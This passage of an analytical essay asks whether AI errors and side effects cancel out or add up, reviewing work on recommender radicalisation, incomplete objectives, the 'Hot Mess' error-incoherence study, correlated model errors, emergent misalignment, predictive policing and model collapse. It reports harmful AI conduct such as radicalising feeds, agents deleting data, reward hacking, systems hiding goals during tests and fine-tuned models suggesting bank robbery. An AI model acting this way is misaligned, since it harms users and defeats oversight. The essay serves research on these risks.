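These results aren't evidence about real people, because the simulation is built on the assumption that users grow more interested in whatever they see. Only field studies can establish how far real opinions drift. The simulation does show that removing the incentive isn't enough wherever that assumption holds.

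### When the harmful posts are also the interesting ones

Farquhar and colleagues describe a case in which the direction would be more worrying. The content that most interests a user, given their current worldview, might also radicalise them. A recommender rewarded for interesting the user would then radicalise them, even if doing so adds nothing to its reward. Farquhar and colleagues call such effects "incentivized side-effects" and leave them for future work.

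A weak correlation is enough to make the side effect add up in one direction. Suppose a recommender always shows the most interesting of 100 posts, interest and radicalising effect both follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.2, and the average post has no radicalising effect. The most interesting of 100 posts is about 2.5 standard deviations above average in interest, so its radicalising effect will on average be 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 standard deviations above zero. Over 1,000 posts, these effects add up to about 500 standard deviations. If the recommender had picked posts at random, the total would typically be about 32 standard deviations (the square root of 1,000) in either direction.

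If the recommender can find the most interesting of a million posts instead of 100, the push per post roughly doubles, because the best of a million draws is 4.9 standard deviations above average. The side effect therefore grows as the recommender gets better at its intended task, even though the reward for radicalising people hasn't changed.

Correlation can also defeat an attempt to remove an incentive. Farquhar and colleagues relate the difficulty of showing stability to a problem that Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman identified in 2021. In Armstrong and Gorman's example, a mobile game chooses each new player's opponent and earns money when players buy weapons. It can increase sales by matching newcomers with a stronger player who carries an expensive weapon. The newcomers lose, attribute the opponent's win to the weapon, and buy it. To prevent this, the designers have the system predict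 purchases from the newcomer's original ranking of the weapons, so that the system gains nothing by changing that ranking.

The redesign works if the system is choosing between an opponent with a plain longsword and one with a flashy sword that costs more but is no better. Losing to either opponent teaches the newcomer that swords are useful, but only losing to the flashy sword changes how the newcomer ranks the two. Since the prediction leaves out that change, the system predicts that it will sell the cheaper sword whichever opponent it picks.

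A problem arises if the flashy weapon is a mace. A newcomer who loses to a mace also learns something about how to fight with one, so knowledge and ranking change together. With invented prices of $5 for the longsword and $20 for the mace, the system has the following data.

| Opponent's weapon | What the newcomer learns to use | Newcomer's ranking | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Equal | $5 |
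| Mace | Mace | Mace higher | $20 |
| Mace | Mace | Equal | Never observed |

To score the opponent with the mace, the system must fill in the last row. If it has learned that purchases depend on the ranking, it will predict $5, and the redesign will work. If it has learned that purchases depend on knowledge, it will predict $20 and keep matching newcomers with mace fighters. Both rules fit the data perfectly. Collecting more data may not help much, because anyone who fits the last row is unusual. Such a player might be an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks, and the system would then treat every newcomer like that artist.

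One of the incentives paper's authors accepted the criticism and replied that a variable isn't safe from influence just because a system has no incentive to control it, particularly if the variable is statistically related to the utility. To make this clearer, the authors had started to speak of an "instrumental" control incentive. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater than that, because a system without such an incentive can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable.

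Armstrong's answer fits the mace better. The $20 prediction comes from sales that the changed ranking helped bring about, so training has rewarded the change after all and attributed its effect to knowledge. That makes the change an optimized effect. Better evidence could fix the problem, such as purchases by players who learned to use the mace from a tutorial instead of by losing to someone who had one. The designers could also protect knowledge the way they protect the ranking. But each variable they protect removes some legitimate reasons for choosing one opponent over another, and eventually the system might as well choose at random.

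Better evidence wouldn't stop a recommender from choosing the radicalising posts. It could predict a user's interest perfectly, count no benefit from changing the user, and still choose them. Radicalisation would then be a side effect, and it would point one way because of how interest and radicalisation are related in the world.

### When the objective leaves something out

Competition for resources can also push side effects in one direction. Many things that people value need the same money, time or attention, and a system's objective does not protect the ones it omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of attributes, such as the diversity of a feed or the well-being of a community. People want more of each attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs between them, and each has a lowest possible value. The system's objective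 rises with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one.

They prove that if such a system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes. That would improve its score, so it couldn't have finished optimizing.

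Their example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The total value to people is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100, so an attribute at level 5 uses 25 of the 100 units and one at level 7 uses 49. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective. The table shows one possible course, assuming that the feed starts with high diversity and well-being and that nothing can fall below zero.

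| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective and the total rise together until the second row, after which the objective keeps rising while the total falls. The last step raises the objective by about 0.1 and lowers the total by 1.9. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the objective, and in each case people eventually ended up worse off than at the start. Any recommender with the same objective and budget would push diversity and well-being down, so running many of them wouldn't make the effects cancel.

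It is debatable whether this is a side effect. *OptArgus* (2026), which presents a system for finding mistakes in optimization models written by language models, gives the example of a staffing model that omits the cost of firing people. Layoffs are free in the model, so its plan may fire and rehire workers repeatedly to adjust capacity. The layoffs are optimized because they are a means to the objective. The strain on the workers' families is a by-product, since the plan would be the same if the families didn't mind. Similarly, taking attention away from diverse content is a means of raising revenue, and the damage to the community is a by-product. A side effect can therefore have a steady direction because it follows from a means that the system uses repeatedly.

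### How far can the omitted things fall?

An attribute at its minimum isn't necessarily a disaster, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also ask when optimization must end badly. Their second theorem applies if, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a compact set (closed and bounded). Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. The condition holds, for example, if resource use and utility both add up across attributes, the resources needed for an extra unit of any attribute never approach zero, and the utility of an extra unit relative to those resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. Then, for any level of utility, optimizing an incomplete objective will end below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

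Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that much depends on this proviso. Suppose people value happiness x and beauty y equally, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither can go below zero. A system that maximises only happiness will end with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 units of each, the total has fallen from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, the total has risen from 4 to 4.25, because there were only 2 units of beauty to lose. Both cases satisfy the compactness condition, so we can't tell from that condition alone whether optimization does harm.

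Neth also finds the condition too strict because it excludes every utility function with a worst possible value. Optimizing an incomplete objective can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Sometimes an omission is harmless. If a unit of beauty is worth twice as much as a unit of happiness and takes the same resources to produce, a system that maximizes beauty alone will also maximize total value.

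The criticism limits the result without refuting it. Omitted attributes still fall to their minimum if the system settles, but whether that is catastrophic depends on how low the minimum is and whether people can recover from it. A feed that loses all its diversity can regain it after a change of settings, but a fish stock that falls to zero cannot recover. Neth also points out that the theorem applies only in the long run and gives no estimate of how long the decline will take.

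Adding the missing attributes to the objective may not be enough. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study objectives that include everything people care about but trade those things off differently than people do. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant on a fixed budget, and its objective rises with both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. The agent can serve more meals by buying cheaper ingredients. With some ways of weighing the two, the plan that scores highest gives up satisfaction entirely, even though the objective rewards it.

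More generally, a state is efficient if nothing in it can improve without something else getting worse. Some objective of this kind will drive the world to a state that people value very little if and only if at least one such state is efficient. Cross and colleagues emphasise that they have shown only that such objectives exist. To say how likely they are, we would need to know which objectives training tends to produce.

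### Holding the omitted things still

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their model, any gain in the objective is a real gain if the system keeps every omitted attribute at its current level and the designers set the objective to match total value at that level. This remedy goes further than a path-specific objective, which holds the delicate variables fixed only in the agent's calculation and lets them change in the world. It is also much harder, because the system must avoid affecting a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

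The designers can instead keep changing the objective. In the first row of the table, an extra unit of budget adds about 0.25 to the total if it goes to revenue or engagement, but only 0.07 if it goes to diversity or well-being, so the designers were right to start with the first two. By the second row, all four return 0.1 per unit, and the designers should stop. The proof guarantees an improvement in each round if the designers always choose the attributes with the highest returns, the system wastes no resources, and the system changes the world slowly compared with how often they update the objective. The guarantee no longer holds if the system can waste resources, because the system might destroy most of a feed's diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. In the worst case, the only safe policy is then to switch it off immediately.

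### Random actions and random goals

In all these cases, the harm has a direction because the system is competent at something else. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an extreme example by comparing two robots that have no information about what people want. One acts on the output of an untrained neural network, so it falls over and lies harmlessly on the floor. The other is superintelligent and maximises a reward that an untrained network assigns to its camera images. It is dangerous even though it isn't trying to hurt anybody, because it rearranges the world into whatever scores highest, which may look nothing like the world we know.

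They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe with almost any fixed objective that rewards outcomes, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable results. Catastrophe here means performance below a threshold between the two robots' results, so it needn't be irreversible. The proof also assumes that optimizing an arbitrary objective is nearly always far worse than acting without any information. The example of the robots makes this plausible, but nobody has measured it.

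This supports the safety argument for systems that act at random, but undermines it for systems that pursue some other goal well. Marklund and colleagues also consider a coding agent maintaining a power grid's software. If it acts at random, it may cause small problems but is unlikely to cause a disaster, because even getting a change accepted into the code takes considerable skill. The grid loses that protection when the agent is more skilled, even if the agent's objective gives it no reason to harm the grid.

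## Do the errors of today's AI systems look random?

Researchers have measured how much language models' mistakes vary from run to run, and how often different models make the same mistake. These studies cover errors rather than side effects, but the safety argument's idea of harmless scatter comes from the study of error. It would be odd to rely on that idea for side effects if it failed for errors.

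### Two models that are wrong equally often

Suppose two models take the same 100-question test many times, and each question has four possible answers. Both models are wrong 60% of the time. The first gets the same 40 questions right in every run, and on each of the other 60 it always gives the same wrong answer. The second's answers vary on every question. It gives the right answer in 40% of runs and each of the three wrong answers in 20%.

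Bias is the part of error that repeats in the same direction when a system runs again, and variance is the part that differs from run to run. To calculate them, write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. The error is the sum of the squared differences from the correct list, so a right answer scores 0 and a wrong one scores 2. Averaged over many runs, the error splits exactly into two parts:

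$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias² is the squared distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance between the model's individual answers and its average answer.

| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer every time | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0% |
| Scattered answers | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 60% |

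Running each model many times and taking its most common answer would give the second model a perfect score, because the right answer comes up twice as often as any wrong one. The first model would still score 40 out of 100.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The share in the last column is what Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, call error-incoherence. For a set of questions q₁, q₂ and so on, it is

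$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{error}(q_i)}$$

The researchers wanted to know whether capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They used a scale from 0, where every error repeats exactly, to 1, where all of the error comes from variance.

They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, which comes in several sizes. All of these can write out their reasoning before they answer. The tests took place in the summer of 2025, so the results describe systems that are now more than a year old. There were four kinds of task:

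- Multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a test of scientific reasoning, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge.
- SWE-bench, in which a model acts as an agent and repairs reported faults in software. The error depends on which automatic tests the repaired code fails.
- Questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Some had fixed options. Others were open-ended and had no correct answer, so the researchers measured only how much the responses varied.
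- An artificial task in which small models learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function.

Unless the set-up required otherwise, they collected at least 30 samples per question, each with a different random seed. For GPQA and MMLU, they also varied the worked examples shown before the question. Their main measure for multiple-choice questions uses a different distance formula from the squared one above, but the squared version gave similar results.

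The usual textbook way to measure variance is to train a model repeatedly. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and varied only what happened when it ran. This affects what their results mean for safety, because a bad habit that another training run would have avoided is variance in the textbook sense but bias in the model that people use, since every copy has it.

The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. The researchers sorted the questions by average reasoning length, divided them into equal groups, and found this rise across the models and tasks they examined. On SWE-bench, where they counted actions instead of words, o3-mini's share started lowest and rose most steeply. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every sample.

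Long reasoning often means that a question is hard, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar in both halves. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that this pattern could be a property of the questions rather than the models, because a short chain of plausible reasoning may support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long chain can support more.

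Another result in the paper also suggests that reasoning length itself isn't the cause. When the researchers set the models to allow more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. So long reasoning is a sign that a model's errors will be inconsistent, but there is little reason to think shortening it would make them consistent.

### Do larger models make more consistent errors?

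The results for model size are mixed. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy MMLU questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, the consistency of their errors stayed the same or fell slightly, though this trend is noisy. In the artificial task, larger models reduced bias much faster than variance. They learned where the lowest point was before they learned to follow a steady path to it.

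The paper also includes a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent.

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the forum writer RobertM argues that the paper emphasises its results selectively, and that coherence stayed the same or increased with model size in most of the experiments. A co-author of the paper replied that two of the three main settings show a clear positive relationship between intelligence and inconsistent errors. But one of those two is the survey, which records impressions rather than errors. Without it, one artificial task shows the relationship, and the results from tests on real language models are mixed. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship inconsistent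 and the result about long tasks their "most robust finding".

### What averaging can't fix

Hägele and colleagues also tested whether averaging answers reduces error. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias didn't change. For the scattered model in the table, averaging ten runs would reduce variance from 0.72 to 0.072 and total error from 1.2 to about 0.55. For the model that repeats its mistakes, the error would stay at 1.2 however many runs were averaged.

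Averaging works for answers because nothing happens until someone uses the average. The researchers point out that it is impractical for actions, since people usually can't undo them and try again. If an agent deletes a customer database in one run out of 30, the company can't average that run with the other 29.

They also divide bias into two parts:

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

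The first part of bias is the gap between the model's average behaviour and its training objective. The second is the gap between that objective and what the designers intended, which is large for a recommender trained on clicks. The researchers believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, where the target was a correct answer or a passed test. They worry that with a badly specified objective it would come to make up most of the error, because variance and the first part of bias both shrink towards zero as models become more capable.

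The researchers therefore suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They also recommend more work on reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't want. These effects are optimized, so the argument from random error doesn't cover them.

### Errors that vary but all do the same harm

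Harms can add up even when variance makes up most of the error. Suppose an agent deletes a file it shouldn't in 10% of runs, and each run scores 1 if this happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average is 0.1, so bias² is 0.01 and variance is 0.09. Error-incoherence is therefore 90%, which makes the errors look almost completely random. Yet a million runs will delete about 100,000 files, and no run will restore one. If the agent improves until it deletes a file in only 1% of runs, error-incoherence rises to 99%.

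Errors cancel only if they fall on both sides of the target, as when a thermometer reads a little high one day and a little low the next. Many harms have only one side, so they don't cancel. Error-incoherence indicates how much rerunning and averaging could help before anyone acts, but not whether the consequences will add up afterwards.

RobertM makes a related objection. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have very high error-incoherence, but he sees no reason to conclude that it won't coherently pursue goals against his interests. The author who replied under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* thought this would be a much better position to be in, because any unintended goal would be unlikely to stay the same across copies of the model or over time. That is a good answer for harms that require a long plan, since a plan fails if the goal keeps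 changing, but a weaker one for harms that take one step, like deleting a file.

They also disagree about deception. RobertM says that a system hiding its real goal could look incoherent but friendly during testing. The author says that such a system would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve an outcome people don't want. This is true of its behaviour as a whole, but a test can detect the bias only if the system acts on its goal during the test. Another commenter points out that choosing at random is the best strategy in some games, so varied behaviour can be a sign of skill. Even a commenter who defends the paper thinks a well-calibrated summary would describe it as "extremely weak evidence" about whether much more capable systems will be confused or scheming.

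The researchers accepted part of the criticism. One wrote that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. They revised the blog post, and the paper now uses the term "error-incoherence".

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure also combines failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of a safety instruction during a long task, never look for information that would have warned it, or have everything it needs and still make a harmful choice. The essay predicts that losing track of instructions explains most of the inconsistency. It proposes, but does not run, a test in which researchers repeat the instruction just before the decision and see whether the behaviour improves. If the prediction is right, these errors vary in timing but all go in the same direction, because forgetting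 a restriction can only make an agent less careful.

### Agents that repeat their mistakes

Some studies have found a good deal of repetition in agents' behaviour. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) analysed 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks that required software tools. The agents reliably picked the same tools in the same order and varied mainly in the inputs they gave those tools. Only the choice and order of tools, not these inputs, predicted whether the agents succeeded.

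*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) finds that on Toolathlon, another test of tool use, the same model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed at the same task in 22.5% of model-task pairs. In the other 77.5%, repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) finds 61 model-task pairs in which the agent behaved consistently on a hard task, and in 52 of these its answer was scored as wrong. The paper classes roughly 70% of such cases as an agent confidently committing to a wrong answer.

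That last result shows that consistency on a hard task is a poor sign that an agent is right. Someone who ran such an agent five times and got the same answer each time could easily draw the wrong conclusion. The result doesn't show that most errors on hard tasks are consistent, because it looks only at the consistent cases.

### Would a different model make different mistakes?

If a model repeats its mistakes, asking a second model helps only if the second makes different ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do so, using published answers from two leaderboards. Helm, run by Stanford, had 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions, and a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, had 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted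 how often the two picked the same wrong answer.

| | Agreement if wrong answers were random | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 13% | 42% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance would predict. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more. In the most striking case, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

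The mistakes of more accurate models were also more likely to be shared, even after the researchers controlled for which company made each model and, where they had the data, for its design and size.

Shared errors weaken the common safeguard of having one model grade another's work. If the grader would have made the same mistake, it marks the wrong answer as correct. At the average rate on Helm, this would happen on 60% of the questions that both models get wrong. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. The graders underrated more accurate models, because a grader marks a right answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong. Shared errors can also affect people directly, for instance when many employers screen applicants with similar models.

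### How much agreement should we expect by chance?

Kim and colleagues' baseline assumes that a model that gets a question wrong is equally likely to choose any of the wrong answers. Real wrong answers aren't equally tempting. Suppose that one of the three attracts 75% of those who get a question wrong and the other two attract 12.5% each. Two models with nothing in common would then agree on

$$0.75^2 + 0.125^2 + 0.125^2 \approx 0.59$$

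or 59% of the questions that both get wrong. That is nearly the whole of the Helm figure.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, develop this objection. Monoculture is reliance by many people or institutions on the same system, or on systems that share components, and papers in this field also use the word for models that agree too much. Nikhil Garg is an author of both papers, so the challenge comes partly from the original team. They used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams, in which the chance that model j is right about item i is

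$$\Phi(a_i \theta_j + d_i)$$

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ turns the result into a probability. Each possible answer to a question counts as a separate item, so the method can account for tempting wrong answers. When Jo and colleagues included difficulty, the correlations between models shrank considerably, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

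Their second experiment showed that this result could be misleading. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the models appeared almost unrelated. With no other models for comparison, mistakes they all made counted as evidence that the questions were hard. The correlation between OpenAI's models reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. This method is therefore less able to detect a monoculture when it includes more of the models being compared.

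Jo and colleagues also proved that for any pattern of agreement, however strong, some baseline makes the models look independent, so an analyst has to decide in advance which kinds of agreement need no further explanation. On the Helm data, they couldn't tell whether the models are independent or too similar for the method to separate them. On Hugging Face, they concluded that some monoculture exists, because the models clustered more by who had built them than by what they were good at.

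The choice of baseline matters a great deal for explaining why models share errors, but much less for whether those errors cancel. If two models choose the same wrong answer, asking both gives no protection, whether they share training data or the answer just looks plausible. The cause does affect the remedy, because more varied models would help if the cause is shared training, but they might still choose the same wrong answer if the question makes it look plausible.

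### A direction that nobody chose

The evidence closest to a real side effect comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning (further training) OpenAI's finished GPT-4o model on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), this didn't happen when the examples contained secure code, or insecure code presented as educational.

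OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that had learned to give incorrect advice about cars. When a user who needed money quickly asked it for ideas, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than training on obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for inaccurate answers, without showing it examples of such answers.

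Models trained on quite different subjects changed in the same way. If the side effects of training had no common direction, training on bad car advice might instead have made a model worse at poetry. To find out why the changes were alike, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled the bad behaviour. The most effective, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

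In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such features in four open-weight models, whose internal settings anyone can download. Strengthening a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned responses up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to those features and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful power. Apparently, the models had already learned these features from human writing, and the narrow training strengthened them.

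Only part of this effect is unoptimized. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues showing that a model can learn the task more easily through a broad change of persona than through a narrow change. Training therefore selected the persona as a means of producing bad car advice. The suggestion to rob a bank is a by-product, because no training example rewarded it. The persona still shaped that suggestion, just as the feed's means of raising revenue shaped the damage to the community.

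However, the effect is uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that harmlessness scores could range from 73 to 99 depending on the question. They also tried to avoid the effect by varying how quickly the model learned during training, but none of the schedules produced a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved much better elsewhere.

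Critics also question how realistic the experiments are, since developers rarely train a model only on bad advice. Minder and colleagues, cited in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, argue that researchers should mix in harmless data to imitate normal training. When Wang and colleagues used a mixture, the result depended on how much of the data was incorrect. Data written by people led to broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent. Zhang and colleagues found that training on chemistry answers from an online forum caused some misalignment even when they used the answers users had rated best, though the worst-rated answers caused more.

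Emergent misalignment is evidence against the premise that side effects have no common direction, but it supports the premise that nothing adapts when people correct them. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on insecure code and completely suppressed its misalignment by fine-tuning it on about 200 harmless examples. They could do this because they already had 44 questions designed to reveal the problem. A developer who tested the model only on car maintenance would have seen only bad advice about cars.

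## When do small errors grow instead of cancelling?

Errors cancel reliably only if they are independent and fall equally on both sides of the target. Very small departures from these conditions are enough to stop the cancelling, and some errors accumulate even when they have no common direction.

### How much correlation is too much?

Suppose N errors each have a standard deviation of σ, and every pair of them has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum contains σ² for each error and ρσ² for each ordered pair. There are N errors and N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

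$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

The fraction shrinks towards zero as N grows, but the ρ in front of it stays. The table shows how far the average typically lies from zero when σ is 1.

| Number of errors | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.001 | ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.141 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.033 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.1 |

If each pair among a million errors has a correlation of 0.01, the average error is about a hundred times less accurate than it would be if the errors were independent. Nobody would notice a correlation that small in a single pair, but a million errors form about 500 billion pairs. With a correlation of ρ, the average of any number of errors can't be more reliable than the average of 1/ρ independent ones, which here is 100. Language models often choose the same wrong answer, so their errors are unlikely to be independent enough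 for averaging to work well.

A constant bias also accumulates instead of cancelling. If each of a million errors has a bias of 0.001σ in the same direction, the biases add up to 1,000σ, which is as large as the typical total of a million independent, unbiased errors. After 100 million errors, the bias contributes 100,000σ and the random part only about 10,000σ. Such a bias is also hard to detect, because it takes about four million observations before a bias of 0.001σ is two standard errors from zero.

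### When one failure is enough

Cancelling can limit harms that add up, but not harms that take only one event, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a database. If each of N independent trials has a chance p of causing the event, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each trial independently has a one-in-a-million chance of an error, the chance of at least one error is about 63% in a million trials and more than 99.99% in ten million. To keep that chance below 1% in a million trials, the error rate has to be about one in 100 million per trial.

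Independence gives no protection here, and it makes a first failure more likely. Suppose a million copies of an agent each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. If they are so alike that they all fail together or not at all, that chance is only one in a million, but a failure would wipe out a million databases. The expected number of failures is one in both cases. Correlation therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe if a single failure is enough to cause one, and raises it if a catastrophe takes multiple failures at once, as when a backup fails along with the system it protects.

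### Early luck that lasts

In these calculations, no error influences the next one. The Pólya urn is a simple model of what can happen when earlier outcomes influence later ones. An urn contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the second draw rises to two thirds.

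After a million flips of a fair coin, the share of heads will almost certainly be within 0.2 percentage points of 50%. The share of red balls in the urn also settles down, because one more ball hardly changes the share when there are already a million. But it can settle anywhere between 0% and 100%, and every value is equally likely. There is a one in five chance that one of the colours will end up with more than 90% of the balls, even though the rules favour neither.

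The formula for correlated errors explains why more draws don't help. In this urn, any two draws have a correlation of 1/3, however far apart they are. Starting with ten balls of each colour lowers the correlation to 1/21, and the share of red then typically ends up within about 11 percentage points of half. With 1,000 of each, it ends up within about one point. Chance draws therefore affect the final share most when the urn holds few balls.

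A feed that shows posts in proportion to their past clicks resembles such an urn. Two equally good posts can end up with very different audiences because the feed keeps showing the one that happened to get the first few clicks.

### Patrols that confirm themselves

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses the urn to model software that decides where to send police based on crime records. In the simplest version, one officer covers two areas, A and B. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, and its colour shows the area. Each day's draw decides where the officer goes, and if the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains a ball of that area's colour. The officer can't discover crimes in the area they don't visit.

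If both areas have the same crime rate, this is a slower Pólya urn. The software settles on a division of patrols that depends on the initial records and on luck, and it never detects that the crime rates are equal.

If the rates differ, the result is more extreme. Suppose a visit to A has a 10% chance of uncovering a crime and a visit to B has an 11% chance. Ensign and colleagues think patrols should match crime, which would give B about 52% of them. Instead, B's share approaches 100%, because both areas' records grow like savings with compound interest and B's grow slightly faster. The proof concerns the very long run, however. If each area starts with one recorded crime and we ignore luck, B will have only about 78% of all records when its own total reaches a million, though that is still far above 52%.

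The difference was larger in a simulation based on estimated drug use in Oakland, California. The area with the most recorded crime should have received 56.7% of patrols, and the area with the second most should have received the rest. Within 1,000 simulated days, the urn model was sending every patrol to the first area.

Nothing in this system rewards sending officers back to the same streets, so the skew is an unoptimized effect. It has a direction because the software learns from data that its own decisions produced.

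Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the records. If patrols go to A 90% of the time, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes that officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. Visits to A then have a total weight of 0.9 × 0.1 and visits to B have the same total weight, 0.1 × 0.9, so the records grow in proportion to the true crime rates. A city could filter its data this way without access to the software's internal workings. When the researchers simulated PredPol, a commercial system, its patrol shares fluctuated wildly between runs. With the filter, they were still noisy but stayed around the correct level. The filter wastes a lot of data when patrols are lopsided. If 99% of them go to one area, it uses the findings from only about 2% of visits.

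Police also learn about crimes from residents, whose reports reach them wherever the patrols are. Ensign and colleagues emphasise that these reports weaken the runaway effect without removing it, but by their own formula the improvement can be very large. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, giving reports and officers' discoveries equal weight reduces B's long-run share of patrols from 100% to 53.6%, close to the correct share of 52.4%. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, and the researchers acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime. If officers' discoveries are skewed too, the filter may also stop working.

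### Models that learn from other models

Text and images made by AI systems end up on the web, where developers collect training data for later systems. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when this cycle repeats. Models lose rare material first and later bear little resemblance to the original data, a decline the paper calls model collapse.

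They identify three sources of error. A finite sample leaves things out, a model may be unable to represent the true pattern, and the training procedure may not find the best fit. Sampling alone is enough to cause collapse. Suppose a text of 10,000 words contains one rare word exactly once. A model learns the frequency of every word perfectly and writes a new text of the same length, choosing each word at random according to those frequencies. The chance that the rare word doesn't appear is

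$$0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 37\%$$

If the word is missing, the next model learns that its frequency is zero, and no later model can produce it. If it does appear, it may appear two or three times. Averaged over both cases, its frequency doesn't change, so the errors have no common direction. The word disappears anyway, because it can't return once its frequency reaches zero. If the process continues long enough, a single word will make up the entire text. The chance that any given word will be the one that remains equals its frequency in the original.

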